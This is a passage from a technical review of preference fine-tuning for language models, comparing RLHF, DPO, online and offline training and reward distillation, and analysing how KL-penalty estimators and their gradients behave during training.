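The explanation that Swamy and colleagues propose requires optimal policies to be harder to learn than the rewards that define them, but the theorem's lossless condition requires the network to represent those policies exactly. Both can hold, since a large network can represent policies that are hard to learn from a limited number of comparisons. But the wider the gap in difficulty, the less safe it is to assume that the network can represent the optimal policies. The satisfiability problem at small β is an extreme case, where the reward is simple but no known method could produce the optimal policy in a reasonable time.

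### Proper and improper learning

Swamy and colleagues explain the advantage of RLHF with a distinction they trace to Valiant's 1984 theory of learning. A proper learner chooses its answer from the class that contains the truth, while an improper learner may choose from a larger class. If the best policy is optimal for a simple reward, RLHF is proper because it considers only such policies, and DPO is improper because it searches all of Π. They note that improper learning can save computation in some problems but may require much more data, and suggest that in preference fine-tuning the extra data matters more than the saved computation.

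An improper learner could still choose a policy from the smaller class, so searching a larger class does harm only when the learner uses the extra freedom to fit noise. The unrestricted fit would do this in the example if the true steps were equal.

The usual argument that a smaller class needs less data also doesn't apply directly. Ng and Russell (2000) argued for learning rewards instead of policies, implicitly assuming that there are far fewer possible rewards than policies. But developers often build reward models at least as large as the policy. When the reward class matches the policy class, as in the equivalence theorems, there are exactly as many rewards as policies.

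Swamy and colleagues therefore rely on the tendency of large networks trained by gradient descent to find simple functions that fit the data, even when they could represent complicated ones. Possible reasons include a bias of gradient descent towards small weights and a bias of the architectures towards smooth functions. The hypothesis doesn't depend on which reason is correct, but it doesn't define R_sim. The theorem assumes that R_sim is fixed before anyone sees the comparisons. In practice, R_sim consists of whatever functions training favours, and Swamy and colleagues suggest that reward models may become more complicated as the dataset grows.

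### Why the restriction is hard to impose directly

Requiring a policy to be optimal for some reward rules out almost no policies, so the restriction comes from requiring the reward to be simple. Any policy that gives every response positive probability is optimal for its own implicit reward. For example, the policy (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) is optimal at β = 1 for the reward (0, −0.405, 0.405).

Developers could penalise large weights in the policy network, which would favour policies that are simple as next-token predictors. But the optimal policy for a simple reward may be a complicated next-token predictor. Developers could also check whether a small network can reproduce the policy's implicit reward, but that network would be a reward model.

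The equal-steps example avoids these difficulties because every policy in the set has a formula. With three responses, turning a reward into a policy takes three multiplications and a division. With responses of many tokens, the policy must output the probability of each next token, which depends on the rewards of all possible continuations. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) describes the same contrast between models that score whole sequences, which must sum over all sequences to give probabilities, and models that only need to normalise one token at a time.

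Let s be the prompt and the tokens so far, and a a possible next token. Under the tilted policy, each complete response has a weight of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β). The probability of a after s is the total weight of the responses that begin with s and a, divided by the total weight of those that begin with s. Each total is the reference probability of the opening tokens times the average of exp(r/β) over reference continuations. Define

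Q(s, a) = β log( average of exp(r(x, y)/β) over continuations drawn from π_ref after s and a ).

The reference probability of s cancels, leaving

π*_r(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/β) / V̂(s),

where V̂(s) is the sum of the numerator over all possible next tokens. This is the formula for the tilted policy again, with Q in place of the reward. Q is the soft Q-function. In reinforcement learning, a Q-function gives the value of an action when the best choices follow it, and "soft" means that the KL penalty is part of the objective.

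Suppose responses have two tokens, with rewards of 2 for AA, 0 for AB, 1 for BA and 1 for BB. The reference gives all four the same probability, and β = 1. The average reward is 1 whether the response begins with A or B, but the soft Q-values differ:

Q(A) = log( (exp(2) + exp(0))/2 ) = 1.434

Q(B) = log( (exp(1) + exp(1))/2 ) = 1

The optimal policy therefore chooses A first with probability exp(1.434)/(exp(1.434) + exp(1)) = 0.607. Starting with A is better because the policy can then choose A again, which it does 88% of the time. The probability of starting with A falls to 0.530 at β = 2, where the stronger penalty makes the later choice less selective, and rises to 0.790 at β = 0.5.

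For long responses, this average, like Z, has far too many terms to compute, and working backwards from complete responses involves an equally unmanageable number of prefixes. The opposite conversion, from policy to reward, is easy because computing the implicit reward of a response requires only its token probabilities under the policy and the reference.

*Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* mentions an example from linguistics in which rewards are simpler to describe than the procedures for obtaining them. In the 1990s, Optimality Theory replaced complex step-by-step procedures for generating linguistic forms with simpler descriptions of the rewards those procedures seemed designed to obtain.

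Searching the set directly would also require solving one optimisation problem inside another. Suppose developers adjust a reward's parameters φ to maximise the likelihood of the policy that is optimal for that reward. They would have to train a policy for every φ, and to improve φ they would need to know how the trained policy's parameters change with φ. The exact formula for this change involves the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of the policy's objective. For a policy with a billion parameters, that matrix has 10¹⁸ entries.

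When the projection is lossless, the trained policy's implicit reward equals the reward with parameters φ, up to constants, so the two have the same loss. Developers can fit the reward without training any policy, and then train a single policy. This is the two-stage procedure of RLHF, which is therefore a shortcut for solving the constrained likelihood problem.

### What DPO learns for each token

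DPO's implicit reward for a response is a sum of one log-ratio per token, β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)). It may look as though DPO learns a reward for each token, which could be as simple as any other reward. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that for an optimal policy these scores behave like a Q-function instead. With V(s) = β log V̂(s), the formula for the next-token probabilities gives

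β log( π*_r(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

V(s) is the value of the situation before the token, so the score measures how much the token improves or worsens the prospects of the response. Reinforcement learning researchers call this difference an advantage. (Rafailov and colleagues include β log π_ref(a|s) in Q, which makes the logits of a language model its Q-values, up to scale and a constant for each prefix.) In the two-token example, the scores are:

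| Response | Reward | Score of first token | Score of second token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 2 | 0.194 | 0.566 | 0.760 |
| AB | 0 | 0.194 | −1.434 | −1.240 |
| BA | 1 | −0.240 | 0 | −0.240 |
| BB | 1 | −0.240 | 0 | −0.240 |

The sums equal the rewards minus log Z, which is 1.240. But the score of the first token depends on what can follow it. If the reward of AA changed, the first-token scores of both A and B would change, even though the rewards of BA and BB would stay the same. A network that outputs these scores has to account for possible continuations before they are generated, whereas a reward model can score the response once it is complete.

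Swamy and colleagues conclude that DPO still faces the difficulty of learning the policy, even though it expresses the policy as a reward. Converting a Q-function into next-token probabilities takes only an exponential and a rescaling, so learning one is effectively learning the other.

*Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) interprets the log-ratios as token-level rewards and assumes that a response's reward is a linear combination of its tokens' rewards. This interpretation is legitimate because comparisons of complete responses determine only the totals, and many ways of dividing a total among tokens lead to the same optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues make this precise using a 1999 result by Ng and colleagues. Adding the change in any function of the prefix to each token's reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and an advantage differs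 from the original reward by exactly the change in the value function V. DPO's scores are therefore a valid set of token rewards, but they include the value of future choices and so need not be simple.

The scores can still be informative. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. They altered a correct summary of a post about a job offer to give the wrong salary and the wrong kind of position. The scores identified the errors even though the training labels applied only to whole summaries, but this was a qualitative check on a few examples. They also tested beam search, which keeps several partial responses and extends the most probable ones. If the scores include future value, this amounts to searching for high reward. With five beams, the win rate against the preferred human summaries rose by 10 to 15%, but with more beams it fell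 and the summaries became much longer. This suggests that the search was exploiting errors in the learned scores.

### Substitutes for the two stages

A method could replace RLHF's second stage, its reward model or both. Reward distillation replaces only the second stage. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, train a reward model r and then fit the policy to it by minimising

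( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − β log( π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x) ) + β log( π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x) ) )²

over pairs of responses. The policy's implicit reward then has the same differences as r. The pairs need no human labels, and developers can compute all the rewards once, before training the policy. The policy never has to generate a response during training.

Fisch and colleagues prove that the minimiser over all policies also maximises the RLHF objective if the reference policy can produce every response and every pair has a positive chance of appearing in the data. Real datasets contain only a tiny fraction of possible pairs. If the toy dataset contained only y₁ and y₂, the probability of y₃ would be undetermined, as in DPO.

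The result also requires an unrestricted policy. Suppose the reward is (0, 1, 2), the policy class keeps the probabilities of y₂ and y₃ in the ratio 3 to 2, and the dataset pairs y₁ equally often with y₂ and y₃. Distillation then sets the shared implicit reward of y₂ and y₃ to 1.5 above that of y₁, which makes their joint probability σ(1.5) = 0.818, while RLHF gives 0.802. If the pairs are instead sampled from any policy in the class, y₂ appears 1.5 times as often as y₃, so the shared reward is 1.4 above that of y₁ and distillation also gives 0.802. Sampling from the policy can therefore matter when the class is restricted, even though it adds no information about preferences.

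A reward model also gives distillation finite targets. Fisch and colleagues show that if a dataset has one label per pair and no response appears twice, a sufficiently flexible policy can reduce the DPO loss towards zero only by making its reward gaps grow without limit. The optimum can even give the preferred responses almost no probability, as long as the rejected ones get far less. An unrestricted reward model trained on the same labels would also have infinite gaps. The targets are finite because regularisation and learned similarities between responses keep the reward model's scores moderate.

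To test robustness, Fisch and colleagues trained on 30,000 comparisons of summaries in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. Distillation did about as well as DPO on unbiased data and significantly better on biased data, especially in a pessimistic version that allows for errors in the reward model. One such version used five reward models trained on subsets with different length biases, so it benefited from the developers' knowledge of which bias to expect and isn't a pure test of simplicity.

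The pessimistic method comes closest to explicitly specifying the set of policies that are optimal for simple rewards. It starts with a list of plausible rewards, each taken from a reward model, and looks for the policy that maximises the worst-case improvement over the reference minus the KL penalty. According to Fisch and colleagues, this is the policy nearest to the reference, by forward KL, among those that are optimal for a reward on the list. This is correct if the list also contains every weighted average of its rewards, but can fail otherwise. Suppose the reference gives two responses equal probability and the list contains the rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1). Any other policy does worse than the reference under one of these rewards, so the best pessimistic policy is the reference itself, which isn't optimal for either.

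Fisch and colleagues also propose a version without a reward model, which adds γ KL(π_ref‖π) to the DPO loss. This is equivalent to being pessimistic over all implicit rewards that fit the comparisons nearly as well as the best one, whether or not they are simple. With the 80% and 65% win rates from the equal-steps example and γ = 0.1, the fitted steps shrink from 1.386 and 0.619 to 1.07 and 0.45, so the policy moves closer to the reference but the steps are still far from equal.

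*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) uses the implicit reward of a policy already trained with DPO, so it also needs no separate reward model. But DPO does not restrict that reward to a simple class. With the same reference and β, the optimal policy for the reward is the DPO policy itself, so exact optimisation would change nothing. Any improvement has to come from changing the reference, new data or the way training proceeds.

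More recent work on verifiable rewards keeps an explicit reward. Zhang and Zhang's penalty on differences in r − β log(π/π_ref) is the distillation loss in another form. It needs no trained reward model but only works for tasks where a program can check the answers. In their ICLR 2026 text, Swamy and colleagues still find it unclear how to enforce the simple-reward restriction without the two stages. They suggest research on algorithms that use a learned reward model without sampling from the current policy.

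*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* regularises the implied reward without training a separate reward model. It adds a temporal-difference term to maximum likelihood on written demonstrations. A temporal difference is the gap between the value of a token and the value of the situation that follows it, and this gap is the reward that the network implies for that token. The method retained more diversity than ordinary fine-tuning while performing well, even without generating new responses. However, it learns from demonstrations rather than comparisons, and regularising token rewards one at a time doesn't ensure that a simple function could compute them all.

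## Experiments comparing RLHF with direct likelihood fitting

If the reward model and the policy come from matching classes, RLHF and direct likelihood fitting should give the same policy. Swamy and colleagues came close to this setting by training both ways from the same starting model and the same human comparisons. RLHF still did better, by about 6 percentage points. They attribute the difference to a generation–verification gap, meaning that good summaries are easier to recognise than to write. Their experiments give stronger evidence that the difference exists than that this gap causes it.

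### Two ways to use the same comparisons

Swamy and colleagues trained models from Pythia, a family of open language models, to summarise Reddit posts in at most 53 tokens. Most of the models had 1.4 or 2.8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on about 117,000 example summaries, then used about 93,000 human comparisons in two ways. In offline DPO, the policy learns directly from the comparisons. In online DPO, the comparisons train a reward model, which is the same fine-tuned network with one linear layer added. The policy then writes 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranks them, and the best and worst form a new pair for the DPO loss.

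Using the DPO loss in both arms removes a common confound, since other studies had compared offline DPO with PPO. It also makes the online arm an unusual form of RLHF. The policy trains only on the pairs, not on the reward model's scores, and it generates all its summaries in one batch before training starts.

GPT-4o compared each model's summaries with human-written ones for 600 posts. The win rates, over three training runs, were:

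| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO, starting from the supervised model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

With 600 posts, a single win rate has a standard error of about 2 points. Starting from the supervised model, online DPO beats offline DPO by 6.4 points at the smaller size and 5.9 at the larger, differences that are probably too large to be due to chance. Both methods took the same number of gradient steps, but online DPO needed extra computation for sampling and the reward model.

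The last row is harder to interpret because online DPO used whichever model wrote the summaries as its reference. In the second round, the penalty therefore measured distance from the offline DPO policy. In the exact theory, tilting twice with the same reward and β gives a policy proportional to π_ref exp(2r/β), which is the optimum for a penalty weight of β/2. Some of the 7.1-point lead over two passes of offline DPO may thus come from a looser penalty.

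Swamy and colleagues describe the training data as the only difference between the arms, but they also multiplied the logits by 10 before computing probabilities in online training, to match the sampling temperature of 0.1. The same β therefore didn't impose the same penalty on the underlying model in both arms.

GPT-4o, used as the judge, might also favour some quirk of the online summaries. To check this, Swamy and colleagues scored the policies without GPT-4o, using the likelihood of the preference data combined with the KL penalty. A round of online DPO improved this score as well, which makes bias in the judge a less likely explanation. But it also means that offline DPO missed a policy that scores better on a measure close to its own objective. That may reflect poor optimisation or a poorly enforced penalty rather than a shortage of data.

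### The value of fresh samples

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) attributed the advantage of online training to sampling from the current policy. They trained models on four datasets covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. Both online and offline training used IPO, a relative of DPO with a squared-error loss, and a separate preference model provided the ground truth. They compared policies at equal KL from the supervised model, so a looser penalty can't explain the result. Online training generally performed better at the same KL and reached a higher peak on every dataset, though the difference in peaks was smaller for chat and harmlessness.

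They then tested five other explanations:

- Online samples are more varied than the fixed dataset.
- The responses in the fixed dataset are of poor quality.
- Policies are worse than preference models at telling good responses from bad.
- The fault lies in losses that contrast two responses.
- Larger policies would close the gap.

None of these explained the gap convincingly. Offline training did improve with a dataset generated by a policy close to the starting one. Tang and colleagues also found that offline policies were better than online ones at picking the preferred response of a pair, but generated worse responses.

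Swamy and colleagues object that the labels on fresh samples come from a reward model fitted to the original comparisons, so they add no information about preferences. This theoretical objection does not rule out other benefits. For example, when the policy class is restricted, reward distillation can match RLHF more closely by using the policy's own samples. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) says that fresh data exposes ranking failures that are less visible in fixed comparisons.

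One of Swamy and colleagues' own experiments gives some support to Tang and colleagues. Swamy's group designed it to test whether reward models do better because they make better use of varied data. The human comparisons involve summaries from many models, so the group built a narrower dataset in which the supervised model wrote both summaries in each pair and GPT-4o chose the winner. If variety were the reason, the advantage of online training should have shrunk. At 1.4 billion parameters, offline DPO won 56.8% of the time, online DPO from the supervised model 58.8%, and online DPO from the offline DPO policy 65.2%. The group rejects the explanation because online DPO from the offline DPO policy won so much more often than offline DPO.

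The middle figure is for offline and online DPO when both learn from the supervised model's own summaries. The difference between them has fallen from 6.4 points to 2.0, which is within the noise. Under the generation–verification explanation, the advantage should remain, because writing summaries is as hard as before relative to judging them. The large gain appears only when the summaries come from a newer policy, as Tang and colleagues would expect.

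This isn't decisive, because GPT-4o both supplied the labels and judged the results. That may have helped offline DPO, since it learned from those labels directly. The 65.2% also came from a second round of training with a new reference.

### Regularisation and optimisation

Another explanation is that offline methods fail to keep the policy near the reference. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that offline methods need preference data with much broader coverage than online methods do. The paper's hybrid method, HyPO, fits the offline comparisons as DPO does but estimates the KL penalty from fresh, unlabelled samples, and it performed better than DPO.

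Three of the researchers behind that work also worked on the Pythia experiments. They accept weak regularisation as a contributing factor but doubt that it fully explains the gap, for several reasons. Adding a reverse KL penalty to DPO doesn't completely close the gap. SimPO, which has no reference policy, does well on several benchmarks. Online training also does better on some tasks where staying near the reference isn't particularly useful.

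Their last argument, that both arms of the Pythia experiment used the same regulariser, is weaker. The DPO loss directly constrains the policy only on the responses in its training pairs. The same formula therefore controls the policy's likely responses when those pairs come from the policy itself, but may not when they come from other models.

Online training might also be an easier optimisation problem. Swamy and colleagues credit Xu and colleagues (2024) with the argument that offline training has to escape extra local minima, and reply that the online and offline arms of their experiment minimise the same loss. They also consider whether redundant data could reduce the computation needed, just as filling in more of a Sudoku grid makes the puzzle easier even if the original clues already determined the answer. To test this, they nearly tripled the data for online DPO by adding the prompts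 from supervised fine-tuning. The win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger.

This shows that online DPO wasn't short of prompts. But the extra summaries came from the same starting policy as the others, so the experiment didn't test whether samples from an improving policy would make optimisation easier.

### Reward models that generalise better

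Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) found in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that sampling from the current policy and actively lowering the probability of some responses both generally improve training. They describe both as mode-seeking, a term for the tendency of reverse-KL projection to concentrate on one peak. Swamy and colleagues also attribute to them the argument that online methods are better at maximising a learned reward whose peak lies outside the preference data. This helps only if reward models remain accurate outside that data.

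Swamy and colleagues compared a separate reward model with two rewards computed from a policy's probabilities, DPO's implicit reward and log π with no reference policy. The table gives the likelihood that each reward assigned to held-out human preferences, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Reward | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO's implicit reward | 0.526 | 0.545 |
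| log π, no reference | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| Separate reward model | 0.593 | 0.610 |

The separate model was also best at choosing among up to 25 new summaries of the same post. These results support the idea that reward models generalise better. Swamy and colleagues argue that this idea leaves open why reward models would generalise better, since all three rewards started from the same network and learned from the same data.

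Some of the difference in likelihood may come from the training settings. The separate reward model had a learning rate ten times that of DPO, because DPO produced better policies at a low rate. A reward can also rank every pair correctly and still get a low likelihood. If it always gives the preferred summary a 53% chance, for example, its likelihood is only 0.53. The best-of-25 test is more convincing because it depends only on the ranking.

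### Evidence that judging is easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues propose that the separate reward model does better because it has less to learn, and that RLHF therefore needs less data than direct fitting. This explanation depends on summaries being easier to judge than to write, which is an empirical question.

Swamy and colleagues first varied the size of the reward model. When a 6.9-billion-parameter policy wrote several summaries of each post, a much smaller reward model picked summaries nearly as good as those picked by a reward model the size of the policy. With a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, larger reward models brought no discernible improvement. Larger policies did produce better summaries. The researchers conclude that approximating the reward takes a smaller network than representing the policy.

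Model size is a crude measure of simplicity. Reward models of every size may have reached the same performance limit because the labels are noisy or there are too few comparisons. Larger policies also get some of their skill from pretraining, before any training on human preferences. Swamy and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to measure the complexity of reward models and policies more precisely, but they haven't done so.

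Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out a difficulty in comparing how well a language model generates text with how well it judges text. The model often gives valid text a low probability simply because the text is rare, so a low probability doesn't mean that the model would judge the text to be wrong. Their measure of consistency corrects for this.

A more direct test is to make judging and writing equally hard and see whether the advantage of online training disappears. Swamy and colleagues tried this in two ways with the 1.4-billion-parameter model. In one, they asked for two-word summaries, which require almost no planning. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs and also judged the results, this time on 6,000 posts. Offline DPO won 21.9% of the time, and a further round of online DPO raised this to 23.2%, a gain of 1.3 points compared with 9.6 for full-length summaries.

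This is the best evidence for their explanation. It also counts somewhat against the view that fresh samples are valuable in themselves, because replacing the offline pairs, which came from GPT-4o, with the policy's own samples helped very little. But besides changing how hard the summaries are to write, shortening them leaves far fewer possible responses, so a fixed dataset can cover them better and weak regularisation should do less harm. With so few words to vary, 25 samples may also give the reward model little to choose from.

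The other test used ROUGE-L as the reward. ROUGE-L measures how many words of a summary appear in the same order in a human-written reference, which the model wasn't given. To predict the score exactly, a reward model would have to have learned the reference for every post, and a policy that had learned the references could copy them. Judging a summary should therefore be about as hard as writing one. Offline DPO scored 0.354, a further round of online DPO scored 0.352, and a second pass of offline DPO scored 0.358.

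The lack of improvement fits the prediction, but a simpler explanation is that a reward model without access to the reference may predict ROUGE-L poorly. Online training with poor labels would fail regardless of why it usually works. Neither test measures the gap between judging and writing, so both also depend on the assumption that it has closed.

Swamy and colleagues also trained on progressively smaller fractions of the human comparisons. Online DPO from the supervised model led offline DPO by a fairly steady 10 to 12 points. This is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where the lead was about 6 points. Their ICLR 2026 submission omits the result on smaller fractions.

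If RLHF's advantage comes from needing less data, it should eventually vanish as the dataset grows. Swamy and colleagues suggest that this would take far more summarisation data than they had, and that reward models may become more complex as they learn from more comparisons. Both are possible, but they make the explanation compatible with either a shrinking gap or a constant one.

### Judging without being able to generate

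The most serious challenge is to the claim that DPO's implicit reward is harder to learn because it must also define a policy that generates good answers. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that an implicit reward can separate right from wrong answers even if its policy almost never gives a right one.

Razin and colleagues show that an implicit reward can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ even when its policy gives correct answers at most exp(δ/β) times as often as the reference. If the reference is right once in a billion attempts and δ is 2β, the policy may be right only about seven times in a billion. Such a policy can keep the reference's probabilities for a response's early tokens and lower the probability of ending the response if the answer is wrong. By then the whole answer is in the network's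 input, so the network only has to check it.

Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find in general. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to tell valid routes from invalid ones. On new examples, the implicit reward was right 99.3% of the time and a separate reward model 98.0%. The policy behind the implicit reward generated no valid routes.

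The experiment shows that an implicit reward needn't generalise badly just because generating is hard. It doesn't show that direct fitting produces good policies, since the policy it produced here was useless as a generator. Swamy and colleagues could still be right that good policies are harder to learn than good rewards, but this result makes the poor accuracy of implicit rewards weaker evidence for that claim.

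Razin and colleagues offer a different reason for that poor accuracy. A separate reward model scores the network's internal representation of a response, which tends to be similar for two answers with the same meaning. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of the response's exact tokens. Since next-token probabilities add up to one, raising the probability of one good wording can lower that of another.

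In a simple test, both kinds of reward were trained to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing. On paraphrases of these responses, the separate reward model was always right, while the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time. In further experiments, six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters were trained on UltraFeedback. Separate reward models did better when the test responses were paraphrases or translations, but implicit rewards did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

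The last result is hard to explain if implicit rewards do worse because they have something more complicated to learn, since that should hurt them on new subjects too. The result for two-word summaries doesn't fit easily with Razin and colleagues' explanation, because sensitivity to particular words gives no obvious reason for a separate reward model to lose its advantage when responses are short.

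### Reasoning, code and action selection

Some results on reasoning agree with Swamy and colleagues. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, prove that using a verifier to guide reinforcement learning or search is far better than imitating successful reasoning traces. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) applies their theory to an agent that proposes several actions and takes the one a learned verifier rates highest. With n training examples, this agent's shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the shortfall of an agent that imitates varied experts shrinks no faster than 1/√n. However, these results concern imitation of demonstrations, whereas DPO also learns from rejected responses.

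*Towards Understanding the Benefits of Online Imitation Learning* offers the policy class as the explanation instead. If the student network can represent the expert's policy, offline imitation already matches the expert on reasoning tasks and on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. Otherwise, offline imitation has a limit that more data can't remove. In the theoretical analysis by Shi and colleagues, the ranking of RLHF, DPO and online DPO likewise depends on what the policy and reward classes can't represent. The Pythia experiments can't rule out this explanation, because nobody knows whether a 1.4-billion-parameter model can represent the optimal policy for summarisation.

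*Aletheia* (2026), a study of models trained to judge code, found a smaller advantage for online training in larger models. On a test of picking the best of several candidate programs, GRPO, which samples from the current policy, beat offline DPO by 23.27 points at 1.5 billion parameters but by only 6.65 at 14 billion. At 7 to 14 billion parameters, training on the policy's own samples made no perceptible difference to how well the models handled problems harder than those in training. The comparison is less controlled than the one with Pythia because the two arms used different algorithms. The results still suggest that experiments on small models may overstate the advantage of online training, although Tang and colleagues found that larger policies didn't remove it.

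Swamy and colleagues predict that the advantage will be larger on tasks that require longer planning, such as extended conversations and work by AI agents. Testing this would require varying how much planning the task needs while keeping the comparisons, the loss and the distance from the reference the same, and none of these studies does that.

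## Estimating and enforcing the KL penalty during training

The toy problem has only three responses, so we can compute its KL penalty exactly. A language model has far too many possible responses to sum over, so developers have to estimate the penalty from samples. A reasonable estimate is fairly easy to get, but training needs the gradient of the penalty, and several widely used implementations compute the gradient of a different quantity.

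### Splitting the divergence into tokens

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the divergence splits into token-level divergences:

KL(π‖π_ref) = average over y drawn from π of [ sum over t of KL( π(·|x, y_<t) ‖ π_ref(·|x, y_<t) ) ],

where y_<t stands for the tokens before position t. Each term compares two distributions over the next token, so a program can compute it exactly by summing over the vocabulary. The number of possible prefixes is still far too large, so the outer average has to come from sampled responses.

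In the two-token example with rewards of 2 for AA, 0 for AB, and 1 for BA and BB, the optimal policy at β = 1 starts with A 60.7% of the time. The first token contributes 0.023 to the KL. The second contributes 0.328 after A and nothing after B, so the total is 0.023 + 0.607 × 0.328 = 0.222.

Most implementations estimate each token's KL term from the single token that the policy sampled, rather than summing over the vocabulary. This takes less memory but adds noise. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*, warn that the simplest such estimate is very noisy and can be negative, which a KL divergence never is. They reduce the noise by Rao–Blackwellisation, which here means replacing the sampled token's log-ratio with its exact average over the vocabulary.

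### Three estimators

Let ρ = π_ref(y)/π(y) for a response y drawn from π. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three estimators:

k1 = −log ρ

k2 = (log ρ)²/2

k3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

The KL divergence is the mean of k1, so k1 has the correct mean, but it is negative whenever the policy makes a response less likely than the reference does. k2 is never negative, but its mean is only approximately right. k3 adds ρ − 1 to k1. The added term averages to zero because the mean of ρ under the policy is the sum of π(y) × π_ref(y)/π(y), which is one, so k3 also has the correct mean. The term also offsets k1's variation, since it is large when k1 is very negative, and k3 is never negative.

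Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the true KL was 0.005, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, compared with 1.42 times for k2 and k3. When the true KL was 0.5, the standard deviation was 2 times the true value for k1, 1.73 times for k2 and 1.7 times for k3. The bias of k2 rose from 0.2% to 25% between the two tests. Schulman concludes that k3 looks strictly better than k2.

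That conclusion depends on the two distributions being fairly close. The table gives exact figures for two policies in the toy problem, the optimum at β = 1 and the nearly collapsed policy (0.01, 0.01, 0.98).

| Estimator | Mean at the optimum | Standard deviation | Mean for the collapsed policy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.323 | 0.77 | 1.48 | 0.74 |
| k2 | 0.345 | 0.22 | 1.37 | 0.78 |
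| k3 | 0.323 | 0.26 | 1.48 | 5.03 |

At the optimum, k3 has a third of the noise of k1. For the collapsed policy, it has seven times as much as k1, because ρ is 50 for y₁ and 30 for y₂. The policy almost never produces these two responses, so a small batch will usually contain only y₃, for which k3 is 0.79, about half the true divergence.

### A correct estimate can have the wrong gradient

The policy affects the average of an estimator in two ways. It determines the estimator's value for each response, and it determines how often each response appears. For an unbiased estimator k, the gradient of the KL therefore has two parts:

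∇KL(π‖π_ref) = average of ∇k + average of k ∇log π(y).

If developers add k to the loss and differentiate the loss, the software treats the sampled responses as fixed and computes only the average of ∇k. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, work out the consequences for each estimator. They use the fact that ∇log π(y) averages to zero under π, which holds because the probabilities always add up to one.

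- For k1, the gradient is ∇log π(y), which averages to zero. The penalty does nothing except add noise.
- For k2, the gradient is log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) ∇log π(y), which is k1 ∇log π(y). Since the average of ∇k1 is zero, this is the full gradient of the KL. The biased estimator thus has the right gradient.
- For k3, the gradient is (1 − ρ) ∇log π(y). The first term averages to zero. In the second, ρ turns the average over π into an average over π_ref, which leaves −(average over π_ref of ∇log π(y)). This is the gradient of the opposite divergence, KL(π_ref‖π).

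Tang and Munos point out that the k3 penalty works only by accident. Its ρ − 1 term is there only to reduce noise, but it sets the strength of the whole penalty. Multiplying that term by any number λ leaves the estimate unbiased but multiplies the gradient by λ.

With k3 in the loss, training on the toy problem at β = 1 moves the policy toward (0.212, 0.222, 0.566), the optimum for the forward KL, instead of the correct optimum, (0.179, 0.292, 0.529). This lowers the objective only slightly, from 1.027 to 1.014. At β = 0.1 the two optima are much further apart. The correct one produces y₁, the worst response, about five times in a billion, while the one for k3 produces it 2.5% of the time. The forward KL grows without limit as a response's probability under the policy approaches zero, so even a weak penalty keeps the policy producing bad responses.

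GRPO normally uses this version of the penalty. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, rewards each one relative to the group's average, and adds k3 for every token to the loss. Dymetman's statement that GRPO optimises average reward minus the KL penalty is therefore true of the formula but not of the usual gradient. This mismatch may explain part of GRPO's shortfall in the comparison by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, but it can't be the main cause of such shortfalls, because PPO normally avoids the problem and also fell short.

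Tang and Munos also measured the effect in language models. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with β = 0.001, the k3 loss and the correct gradient reached similar rewards at the same KL. They suggest this happened because the policy stayed so close to the reference that the two directions of KL nearly agreed. In a second experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL alone, with the two models starting far apart. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while the k3 loss made little progress.

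### Putting the penalty in the reward

Developers can avoid the problem by subtracting βk1 from the reward and treating k1 as a constant when they compute the gradient. Policy-gradient methods multiply each response's reward by ∇log π(y), so the penalty contributes k1 ∇log π(y), which is correct on average. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT this way.

The same placement makes k3 worse. Its contribution to the gradient averages to

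∇KL(π‖π_ref) − ∇KL(π_ref‖π),

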